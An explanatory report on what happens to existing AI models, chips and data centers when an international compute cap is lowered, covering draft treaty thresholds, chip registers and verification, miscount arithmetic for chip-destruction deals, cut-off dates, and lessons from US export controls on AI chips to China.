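# What happens to existing AI models, chips and data centers when a cap on AI is lowered

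## Why a lower cap leaves models and chips above the limit

In proposals for international AI agreements, a cap is a limit on the computing power that a developer may use to train an AI model, or on the number of AI chips that an owner may hold in one place. No international cap is in force, but several groups have drafted one, and some of the drafts include a procedure for lowering the limit later. When a cap is lowered, some models, chips and data centers that complied with the old limit exceed the new one, although their owners have changed nothing. The existing stock is all the models, chips and data centers that exist when the cap is lowered, and the excess is the part of that stock above the new cap.

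### What a cap measures

The models are neural networks. A network's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To find good values for the weights during training, a computer runs the network on a huge body of text, compares its predictions with the real text, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. Developers call the first large run pre-training. In post-training, further runs train the model to solve science problems, write code or behave as an assistant. Running the finished model is called inference and doesn't change the weights. The weights are then stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable chips. Developers of open-weight models put that file online for anyone to download.

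*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two measures of computing with similar names. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the arithmetic steps in a whole training run. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip or group of chips works. The usual yardstick for speed is Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. One H100-equivalent is that much capacity, whatever the make of chip.

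The number of chips determines how long a training run of a given size takes. Sixteen H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, need about a week at full speed for a run of 10^22 FLOP (a 1 followed by 22 zeros) and about two years for 10^24 FLOP. Developers of leading models therefore put thousands of chips in a data center, a building with the power supply, cooling and networking to run them together. Drafters limit chips as well as FLOP so that an owner with only a small cluster outside the inspectors' view cannot finish a forbidden run in any useful time.

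### Why the number has to come down

A fixed FLOP limit becomes less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed to a third each year, so a model that took 9 units would take 3 a year later and 1 the year after that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that at this rate, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor would also fall to a third each year.

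A newer estimate is about twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that capability *C* depends on training computation *F* as

C = k log F + b

where *k* is the gain from more computation and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. To isolate *k* they looked inside three families of Meta's Llama models, because the members of a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability thus fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

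The sixfold estimate is the middle of a very wide range. Estimates across the three model families run from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, with central figures of 20 for Llama 3.1 and 4 and 5 for the other two. When the researchers tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, they got ninefold. They also had to assume that progress is equally fast at every scale, since they lacked the data to check. A treaty that divided its cap by a fixed number every January would rely on a rate nobody has measured well, which is a reason to prefer a scheduled review.

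Even under the lower estimate, models and chips soon end up above the limit. A developer could legally train a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP under a cap that starts at 10^26, and that model would be over the limit once the cap fell below 8 × 10^25.

| Years after the start | Cap, falling threefold a year | The model against that cap | Cap, falling sixfold a year | The model against that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
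| 0 | 10^26 | 0.8 times | 10^26 | 0.8 times |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.4 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.8 times |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 7.2 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 29 times |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 22 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 173 times |

After two years at the slower rate, the model is more than seven times over the limit. A falling limit affects chips in the same way. Suppose the rule lets an owner keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without inspection, and this allowance is divided by three each year. It falls to about five after one year and fewer than two after two, so a university laboratory with a dozen H100s would break the rule before the first year ends. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor them.

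Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 by the 2024 estimate, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that could force an unscheduled cut in the cap, with little warning for owners. Scher and colleagues propose slowing progress by restricting research into better training methods. If that worked, caps could stay put for longer and fewer models and chips would end up above them. How much longer is unknown, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the effect of research bans on falling thresholds as a question for further study.

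### Keeping pace, or responding to danger

A cap may be lowered because of algorithmic progress or because of new evidence that models already within the limit are more dangerous than the drafters believed. Both reasons can lead to the same new limit, but only the second involves a reassessment of how dangerous the existing models are.

When regulators lower the cap to keep pace with better training methods, the compute limit falls but the permitted level of ability stays the same. If methods improve threefold a year, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP is about as able as one trained two years later with 9 × 10^24, which the new cap of 1.1 × 10^25 allows. The old model therefore exceeds the new limit even though its ability is roughly at a level the cap still permits. This equivalence is rough, because further post-training or better use of inference can raise the old model's ability. Old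 chips differ from old models because better methods let the same chips train a stronger model.

Now suppose that testers discover that models of this ability can do serious harm, and regulators respond by cutting the cap to the same 1.1 × 10^25. The old model is what worried them, so leaving it in use would defeat the purpose of the cut. An order that lowers a cap should therefore state its reason, because how to treat the models and chips above the new limit depends on that reason.

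To keep the threshold up to date, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly and lower it whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than its predecessors needed. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the FLOP threshold without a full vote of Parliament. For emergencies, Scher and colleagues propose letting the head of the treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it.

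### The thresholds on the table

The most detailed of the proposals is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, published in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that believes superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, according to its *Summary* of the draft. The treaty's fifteen articles describe a coalition that the United States and China would lead, with a council of those two countries at the top and a Coalition Technical Body to track chips, watch training runs and adjust the limits. The aim is to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using present-day AI. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

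Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four give figures: the MIRI draft, the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Conversions of speed into H100s in the table below use the 16-bit figure given earlier.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training needs a license or monitoring above | Computing speed banned above | Computing speed needs a license or monitoring above |
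|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

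The limits in the outright bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Algorithmic progress would make up that difference in a little over six years at threefold a year, and in under four at sixfold, so a treaty that began with the highest limit could reach MIRI's within a few review cycles. An owner whose cluster is above a monitoring threshold can comply by registering it and admitting inspectors, but those steps would not bring anything above a ban's limit into compliance.

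Some existing models would exceed MIRI's cap on its first day. Scher and colleagues set the cap slightly below the training compute of strong open-weight models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

### Three answers for the excess

*Grandfathering* lets an excess item stay lawful because it predates the new rule. The permission may be permanent or may depend on conditions, such as a ban on further training, which is roughly how the MIRI draft treats existing models. *Phased retirement* removes excess items over a set period. The owner of a data center might have to switch off every chip that reaches a certain age, or a fixed share of the excess each year. *Destruction* requires the owner to delete every copy of the weights or break up the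 chips by a deadline, usually with inspectors present.

For the model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, these answers mean continued use, a last date of service, or deletion. Ordering deletion is realistic only while the developer controls all the copies, because once other people have downloaded the weights, no regulator can be sure of finding them all. A drafter can also combine the answers, for example by keeping old models and retiring old chips.

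### The politics in late 2026

On September 12, 2026, the heads of four companies endorsed a coordinated slowdown in AI: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google's parent Alphabet. More than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement in favor of one, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said there could be guardrails but that he wanted to stay ahead of China, because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026).

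A treaty looked unlikely after that. According to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, the executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be impossible to achieve. Congress was divided, and Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that major legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident.

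The companies have kept discussing limits of their own. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each laboratory adopt "common limits" and cross each one only after its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. The main measure would be pretraining loss, which is low when a model predicts text well after pre-training. Loss measures a run's result regardless of the resources used, so a limit on loss would not need lowering each time someone found a more efficient way to pre-train. But it would miss gains from post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures on Anthropic's behalf but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

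National FLOP thresholds, which trigger legal duties but do not forbid anything, are also in dispute. On November 30, David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump on AI, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25. He said it was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 he associated with leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days later, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

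The disclosure affects where a cap would have to start. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation, because the figure includes post-training, and small unmonitored clusters may be closer to dangerous than the agreements' designers assumed. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, and that the answer depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. The two points are compatible. An international cap of 10^26 would have left most of the year's Claude models lawful, and a later cut to 10^25 could have put many of them over the limit. Outsiders cannot say how many, because AI companies usually keep their training computation secret.

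## Counting the models, chips and data centers that already exist

Before a country can keep, retire or destroy whatever exceeds the lowered cap, it needs a baseline record of which models and chips it had on a fixed date, where they were and who controlled them. Other countries need a way to check that record. Models are harder to count than chips because they are files that anyone with access can copy. Chips are physical objects that come from a handful of factories, and most of them sit in large buildings with heavy power lines.

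### The chip register in the MIRI draft

Article V of the MIRI draft treaty applies to any set of AI chips with more computing speed, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues define chips as one set if they are in the same place, work on a job together, or have links between machines that carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would count if they were in one building.

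Each country would have 120 days from the treaty's start to find every such cluster on its territory, register it and bring it into a facility open to inspectors. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them, and the country would have to update it at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, at home or abroad, the country would have to give the Coalition Technical Body 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, since an owner could otherwise write it off, repair it and run it secretly. An owner could not avoid the rule by splitting a cluster into groups of 16.

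Owners would keep their property. A large data center could stay where it is if inspectors can secure and monitor it. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who come forward. Scher and colleagues see destroying the chips as the only feasible alternative, because inspectors have no secure way to verify remotely what today's chips are computing.

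### Largest sites first

A single deadline would give a laboratory with 20 chips the same amount of time as a company with 200,000, so the notes to Article V offer a staged alternative. Sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents have ten days, sites above 10,000 have 30 more days, and smaller sites follow. An appendix to the draft contains a faster schedule, which the table compares with the time a cluster of each size would need to reach MIRI's training cap of 10^24 FLOP.

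| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | On the register by | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | day 1 | easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 | probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 | unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 | hard |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 | hardest |

Except at the very largest sites, each deadline falls at about the time an unregistered cluster could finish a forbidden run. Starting with the largest sites also covers most of the chips quickly, because a small number of sites hold most of them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this order gives owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

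Article V requires a complete register within 120 days, but in the appendix the search for clusters of 16 to 100 is expected to continue into the second year. The appendix requires owners to report all covered clusters by day 100, so the longer period is mainly for finding those who failed to report. A drafter could avoid this mismatch by setting one deadline for declaring chips and a later one for verifying the declarations.

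### Checking what owners declare

Inspectors could start from a list of data centers or a list of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for chips. A government that already had the chips could probably hide a site with 5,000 of them, and it could then link many such sites for one training run. Hiding also gets easier over time, because the computing done per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. Public data also support starting from chips, since the large AI data centers listed by the research group Epoch AI account for only a minority of the world's estimated AI computing.

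Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose a census of existing chips. Their wider plan would require AI chips to include a tamper-resistant processor that can prove how the chip has behaved. Chips made before that requirement would lack the processor, so somebody would have to find and oversee them. The census would draw on chip makers' records and any government registries, and owners might later send in some of the chips for retrofitting. Aarne and Petrie would set the registration threshold low because keeping a chip on a list costs little, and inspectors would already know where the chip is if it later proved more dangerous than expected.

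Aarne and Petrie expect very high coverage, because a small number of multinational companies own most of these chips and already keep records for export controls. Inspectors could also compare the chips that owners declare with the output of a few suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does roughly 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip, and that three companies make the fast memory. But a government can press companies under its control to falsify records, and Aarne and Petrie concede that nobody could conclusively prove that a government has no secret data center.

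Random inspection can test the register itself. If inspectors check a random fraction *p* of the entries and *n* entries are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Aarne and Petrie apply this reasoning to testing newly made devices. Testing one device in a thousand would catch a batch of 1,000 bad devices about 63 percent of the time. But inspectors can only sample chips that are on the register. To find unregistered chips, Scher and colleagues suggest using sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers, satellite images and electricity data. Inspectors might even visit every aluminum smelter, because a smelter draws about as much power as a large data center and could conceal one.

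Comparing two countries' trade statistics offers another check, because it can reveal discrepancies that neither country's figures show alone. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling of AI chips.

### Exempting consumer chips

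Aarne and Petrie think a register could leave out gaming chips, even though the best ones are not dramatically weaker for AI than data center chips and may give more computing for the money. In their view, there are too few gaming chips to rival large data centers, and a buyer who tried to collect a large share would attract attention. They also consider it unlikely that anyone will ever train a leading model across thousands of home computers. Recalling the gaming chips already in people's homes would also be impractical. As a precaution, regulators could ask distributors to document a random sample of sales.

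The exemption is risky because a few consumer chips are enough to run a model or adjust it with a little further training. Aarne and Petrie accept that risk because they assume developers will keep the weights of powerful models secure, but that assumption is false for any open-weight model.

Aarne and Petrie also have a different aim from MIRI. They think it is enough to govern the most advanced models of the day, because better training methods help the companies with the most chips as well as everyone else. MIRI wants to stop anyone from passing a fixed level of danger, so a gaming computer becomes a concern once methods improve enough. The MIRI draft therefore applies its threshold of 16 H100-equivalents to consumer hardware that can do AI work as well, and the register would include a warehouse full of gaming cards but not a household with one. This wording is safer for a cap that is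 meant to fall, because inspectors can lower the threshold without first revisiting an exemption for consumer hardware.

### How many chips there are

Outsiders can already make a rough baseline count of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number sold from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. To estimate who owns the chips, Epoch AI combines Nvidia's statements about its largest customers with analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending.

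By the end of 2025, buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The owners' shares in the table below come mainly from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and the figure for smuggled chips comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Stock at the end of 2025 | Estimate | Margin or gap |
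|---|---|---|
| World, chips sold | about 20 million H100-equivalents | no interval for the total |
| World, chips running | 12 to 16 million | depends on how long installation takes |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | 71% of the world total | no interval |
| Google alone | about 5 million | its own TPU chips: 3.1 to 4.5 million |
| Chinese companies, through legal channels | just over 5% of the world total | leaves out smuggled chips and rented computing |
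| Smuggled into China | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Most of the 90 percent intervals for individual chips and quarters run from about two-thirds of the central figure to 1.5 times it. The Nvidia estimates are the most reliable and Amazon's the least. Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, though it expects this to matter little while the stock is growing so fast. In April 2026, Epoch found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent.

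The count of smuggled chips is the least certain. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways, by counting chips that left legal supply chains abroad and by counting chips that dealers inside China had on offer. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but the total depends on the share of smuggling that has been detected, which Epoch puts at between 10 and 80 percent. An earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk, 452,000, was lower than Epoch's, but its interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million overlaps most of Epoch's interval. For chips sold legally, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* has its widest margins on older models such as the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, whereas it designed later models specially for China.

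Counting chips by owner gives different totals from counting them by location, since American companies also build data centers abroad. By location, the United States has received 72 percent of AI computing since 2022 and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The company using a chip often doesn't own it. OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost all of them rented. Even for Google's own laboratory, DeepMind, the total is uncertain, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts it anywhere from around 1 million to 2.5 million. The MIRI draft makes each country responsible for registering the chips located there. A rule that set limits for each company would also have to say whether a rented chip counts toward its owner's limit or its user's.

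These totals go out of date quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of everything sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expected the world's stock to double or triple during 2026, to between 40 and 60 million. At that pace, the stock would grow by 19 to 32 percent between updates of a register revised every 90 days. Inspectors would therefore have to register new chips as they leave the factory, and the MIRI draft would halt production at any plant where they cannot.

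The text of the rule needs to define "H100-equivalent". MIRI converts chips into this unit by their speed on 16-bit numbers, while Epoch uses their speed on 8-bit numbers. The two methods agree for most chips, but some makes would count for more under one method than under the other.

### Destroying a fraction of each side's chips

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a deal in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reached an agreed level of ability. The deal would need an accurate count of chips but very little monitoring afterwards. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed, but they have to monitor a working chip for as long as it runs to confirm that nobody is using it to build a stronger model. Greenblatt considers the deal easier to enforce than a comprehensive agreement but worse than a well-executed one,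 which would leave the chips available for safety research and ordinary business.

Each side would need to know roughly how many chips the other has. Greenblatt thinks intelligence agencies could probably estimate the number to within 5 percent. He doesn't expect either country to actively hide chips until quite late, so normal business records should exist, and governments could let each other inspect their records during the negotiations.

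One reply disputes the 5 percent figure. Two well-known sources, the research firm SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg, differ by 50 percent on how many chips Huawei made in 2025, and the critic doubts that intelligence agencies will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. China might also reasonably distrust American chip makers' production records. The disagreement over Huawei barely affects the world total, since Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026. But it matters a great deal for China's total, because Huawei has become the country's largest source of AI computing. Given the added uncertainty about smuggled chips, public evidence seems insufficient to estimate China's stock within 5 percent. Agencies with access to company records might achieve that accuracy for American chips.

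Another objection is that a cut would waste chips. People looking for a precedent point to START and New START, the treaties under which Washington and Moscow reduced their nuclear arsenals. But surplus warheads have almost no peaceful use, apart from the uranium in some of them, while even old AI chips can do useful civilian work. This loss gives both governments a reason to prefer a small cut, which can also work even if the count is inaccurate.

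### What a miscount does

Suppose a country hides a share *h* of its chips and destroys a share *d* of the ones it declares. Taking its whole stock as 1, it keeps the hidden chips, *h*, and the surviving declared chips, (1 − h)(1 − d). The deal was meant to leave 1 − d. Dividing what remains by what was intended gives

1 + hd/(1 − d)

The cut doesn't reduce the number of hidden chips, so the deeper it is, the larger the fraction of the remaining chips that are hidden. The last column of the table solves the formula for the hidden share and gives the largest value that keeps the overshoot within 10 percent.

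| Share of declared chips destroyed | Remaining stock if 5% is hidden | Remaining stock if a third is hidden | Hidden share that keeps the overshoot within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.05 times the intended amount | 1.33 times | 10% |
| 90% | 1.45 times | 4 times | 1.1% |
| 99% | about 6 times | 34 times | 0.1% |

A census that misses a third of a country's AI computing is a realistic case to plan for. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of all the AI computing in China, and a census based on chipmakers' sales records would assign those chips to buyers in other countries.

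Hidden chips also change the balance between the two sides. If one country has seven times as many chips as its rival and both honestly destroy 90 percent, the ratio stays at seven to one. If the rival instead hides a third of its chips and destroys 90 percent of the rest, it keeps 40 percent of its original stock, and the ratio falls to 1.75 to one. The country with more chips would have good reason to refuse a deep cut until it trusted the count.

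Dividing a deep cut into several shallow ones helps only if inspectors use the time between cuts to find more of the hidden chips. If they find none, three successive halvings destroy 87.5 percent of the declared chips, but a country that hid 5 percent of its chips still ends with 1.35 times the intended number. Drafters could make each further cut conditional on a new count, with a maximum allowed error that shrinks as the total cut deepens.

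### Counting models

A register of models would need an entry for each set of weights, with the developer, the date and the computation used in training. That computation equals the number of chips multiplied by their maximum speed, the fraction of that speed they achieved, and the running time. Inspectors with access to a data center's logs could check a developer's figure with this formula. Outsiders usually lack the logs and have to estimate the figure.

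The number of models depends heavily on the definition. *Artificial Intelligence* uses Epoch's data to count 30 frontier models for 2022, 121 for 2023 and 168 for 2024, a total of 319 in three years. Counting only models above MIRI's training cap gave at most 100 by mid-2025. Modified versions complicate the count because a developer who trains an existing model further produces a new set of weights. The MIRI draft treats any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, which has its own, lower cap. A register should therefore record which model each modified version came from, or an owner could present an old model as a new, smaller one.

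No register can establish how many copies of a model exist. Chips have to be made in a factory, and destroying one reduces the total, but a file of weights can be copied without a factory or scarce materials, and the copy is as good as the original. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A small breach therefore does far more damage with weights than with chips. Aarne and Petrie note that a rule-breaker would have to tamper with a large number of chips to develop a forbidden model, but might need to tamper with only one to extract a finished model.

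The miscount formula is not useful for weights, because a developer who hides one copy out of a thousand keeps the whole model, while a country that hides 5 percent of its chips keeps only 5 percent of its computing power. A register can record which organizations received the weights, which machines hold them, and whether the developer ever published them. Running many copies at once still takes many chips, so the chip register limits how widely anyone can use a hidden model, even if inspectors never find the file.

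## Fixing the cut-off date and preventing a rush to build before it

The drafter of a register has to choose a cut-off date, the date by which an item must have existed to count as existing stock. Any chip or model that appears later must fit under the lowered cap from the start, so owners have a strong reason to acquire chips and models before that date.

### Which day, and which event

The cut-off can fall on the day a government formally proposes the cut, the day the parties agree to it, or the day it takes effect. The effective date is the easiest to defend, because everyone can read the final rule before it applies, but it gives owners the whole period of negotiation and ratification in which to buy. The proposal date removes that opportunity, but proposals often fail or change, and a company that stopped buying after each one would fall behind needlessly. By the day of agreement the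 text is settled, though the talks will probably have leaked by then.

The cut-off date can be earlier than the compliance deadline. For example, a rule could exempt only chips that existed on June 1 and give owners until December to deal with the rest.

For chips, the rule must also name the event that has to happen by the cut-off, such as an order, a shipment or an installation. An order is weak evidence because it costs little to place, the buyer can often cancel it, and two cooperative companies can backdate it. A shipment leaves records with carriers and customs offices, which usually have no stake in the date. Inspectors can see an installed chip, but an installation test penalizes owners whose chips are waiting for a building or a power line. By Epoch AI's estimates, an installation test at the end of 2025 would have left out 4 to 8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold.

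The difficult case for models is a training run that has begun but not finished. Suppose a developer has planned a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP and completed 3 × 10^25 of it on the day the cap falls to 10^25. If the rule exempts every run already under way, the developer can continue even past the planned end, because a training run has no natural stopping point. Other developers would start runs before the cut-off date just to qualify for the exemption. If the rule exempts only finished models, the developer loses months of work.

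One compromise is to use checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during a run. The last checkpoint before the cut-off could count as an existing model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, with any further training subject to the new cap. The developer would still lose the marked improvement that usually comes in the final stretch of a run, when the adjustments to the weights become very small. A drafter could allow a short finishing run with a fixed FLOP budget.

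### How much a warning period adds

If the world's stock of chips grows by a factor *g* each year, *m* months' notice multiplies the exempt stock by

g^(m/12)

The table starts with a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, the middle of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2026, and applies the growth that Epoch AI expected for that year, a doubling or tripling.

| Notice | Exempt stock if it doubles each year | Exempt stock if it triples each year | Chips added (H100-equivalents) |
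|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.19 times | 1.32 times | 9 to 16 million |
| 6 months | 1.41 times | 1.73 times | 21 to 37 million |
| 12 months | 2 times | 3 times | 50 to 100 million |

Even three months' notice would add about half as many chips as the world had bought by the end of 2025, and possibly more. If the agreement then halved the exempt stock, a year's notice at the slower rate would cancel the cut. At the faster rate, the world would end up with 50% more chips than on the day of the announcement.

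These figures assume that owners keep buying at the usual pace. A rush to buy before the cut-off date would add more, but a worldwide rush is limited by how much a few chip-packaging and memory plants can make by then. Buyers in a single country are less limited, because they can outbid customers elsewhere.

The notice period before a lower cap takes effect needs to be much shorter for models than for chips. The chip stock grows by only 3 or 4 percent in two weeks, but in that time a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its maximum speed could complete a training run of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. In 90 days, the cluster could complete a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times a cap of 10^26.

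### What US chip controls show

The best evidence on such rushes comes from American restrictions on selling AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, has changed these rules repeatedly since 2022. They are an imperfect model for a cap because they limit exports rather than how many chips a Chinese company may own. Still, each time officials tightened the rules, they had to decide what would happen to chips already delivered, goods in transit and unfilled orders.

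| Measure | Announced | Applied from | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chip thresholds | October 7, 2022 | October 21, 2022 | 14 days |
| Tighter thresholds | October 17, 2023 | November 17, 2023 | 31 days, cut to 6 for Nvidia's main chips |
| Further chip and equipment controls | December 2, 2024 | December 2, 2024; most provisions December 31 | none to 29 days |
| Worldwide licensing (AI Diffusion Rule) | January 13, 2025 | most provisions due May 15, 2025 | 122 days, never enforced |
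| H20 restriction | April 9, 2025, by letter to Nvidia | immediately | none |
| Overseas data centers | November 16, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | 3 days; 90 more for existing services |

### The 2022 thresholds and the chips designed around them

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export a chip to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip performing 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and an H100 scores about 15,800. Officials would presume against granting most licenses.

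A savings clause, which lets transactions already under way finish, covered only goods that were on the dock, aboard a carrier or on their way to a port on October 7, the day of the announcement. Those goods had until November 7 to leave. Unfilled orders did not qualify. Sellers could not gain the extra time by rushing goods to the dock during the two weeks between the announcement and the start of the license requirement for chips.

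Chinese owners kept the chips they already had. Sellers could continue repairing them and updating their software if the original export and the current use were lawful. This permission didn't cover supercomputers above a set speed and density, so their owners might struggle to maintain them. The only relief for continuing business relationships was a temporary license, valid until April 7, 2023, that let companies headquartered outside China and certain other countries keep assembling and testing chips in China for customers elsewhere.

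The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by selling chips that met just one. Its A800 had the processing speed of the restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The H800 was a similarly modified H100. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new controls. About $1 billion of that was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, and the rest was for chips due in 2024.

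The new controls came in October. Officials said a threshold for performance density would capture the A800 and H800, according to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily. Performance density is the processing score divided by the chip's area, and limiting it keeps buyers from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips. A chip now needed a license if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and was dense enough, regardless of its connection speed.

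In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed with companies that longer notice would reduce confusion. But it argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire important chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The bureau gave 30 days' notice for most provisions, and within a week the government told Nvidia that the restrictions on its main data center chips applied immediately. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might have to cancel more than $5 billion of Chinese orders for 2024.

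The badly drawn threshold allowed a year of lawful sales, and the chips that arrived in time stayed in use. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, one of the models above the MIRI draft's training cap. It is harder to say how much of the buying was a rush, because Chinese companies also wanted chips for ordinary commercial reasons.

### The H20 and the limits of surprise

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370, just below a limit of 2,400 in the 2023 rule. Its 16-bit processing speed is only 0.15 times that of an H100, but it reads its memory faster, so it is much better at running models than you would expect from that speed. A cap that counts chips only by processing speed would allow the same kind of design.

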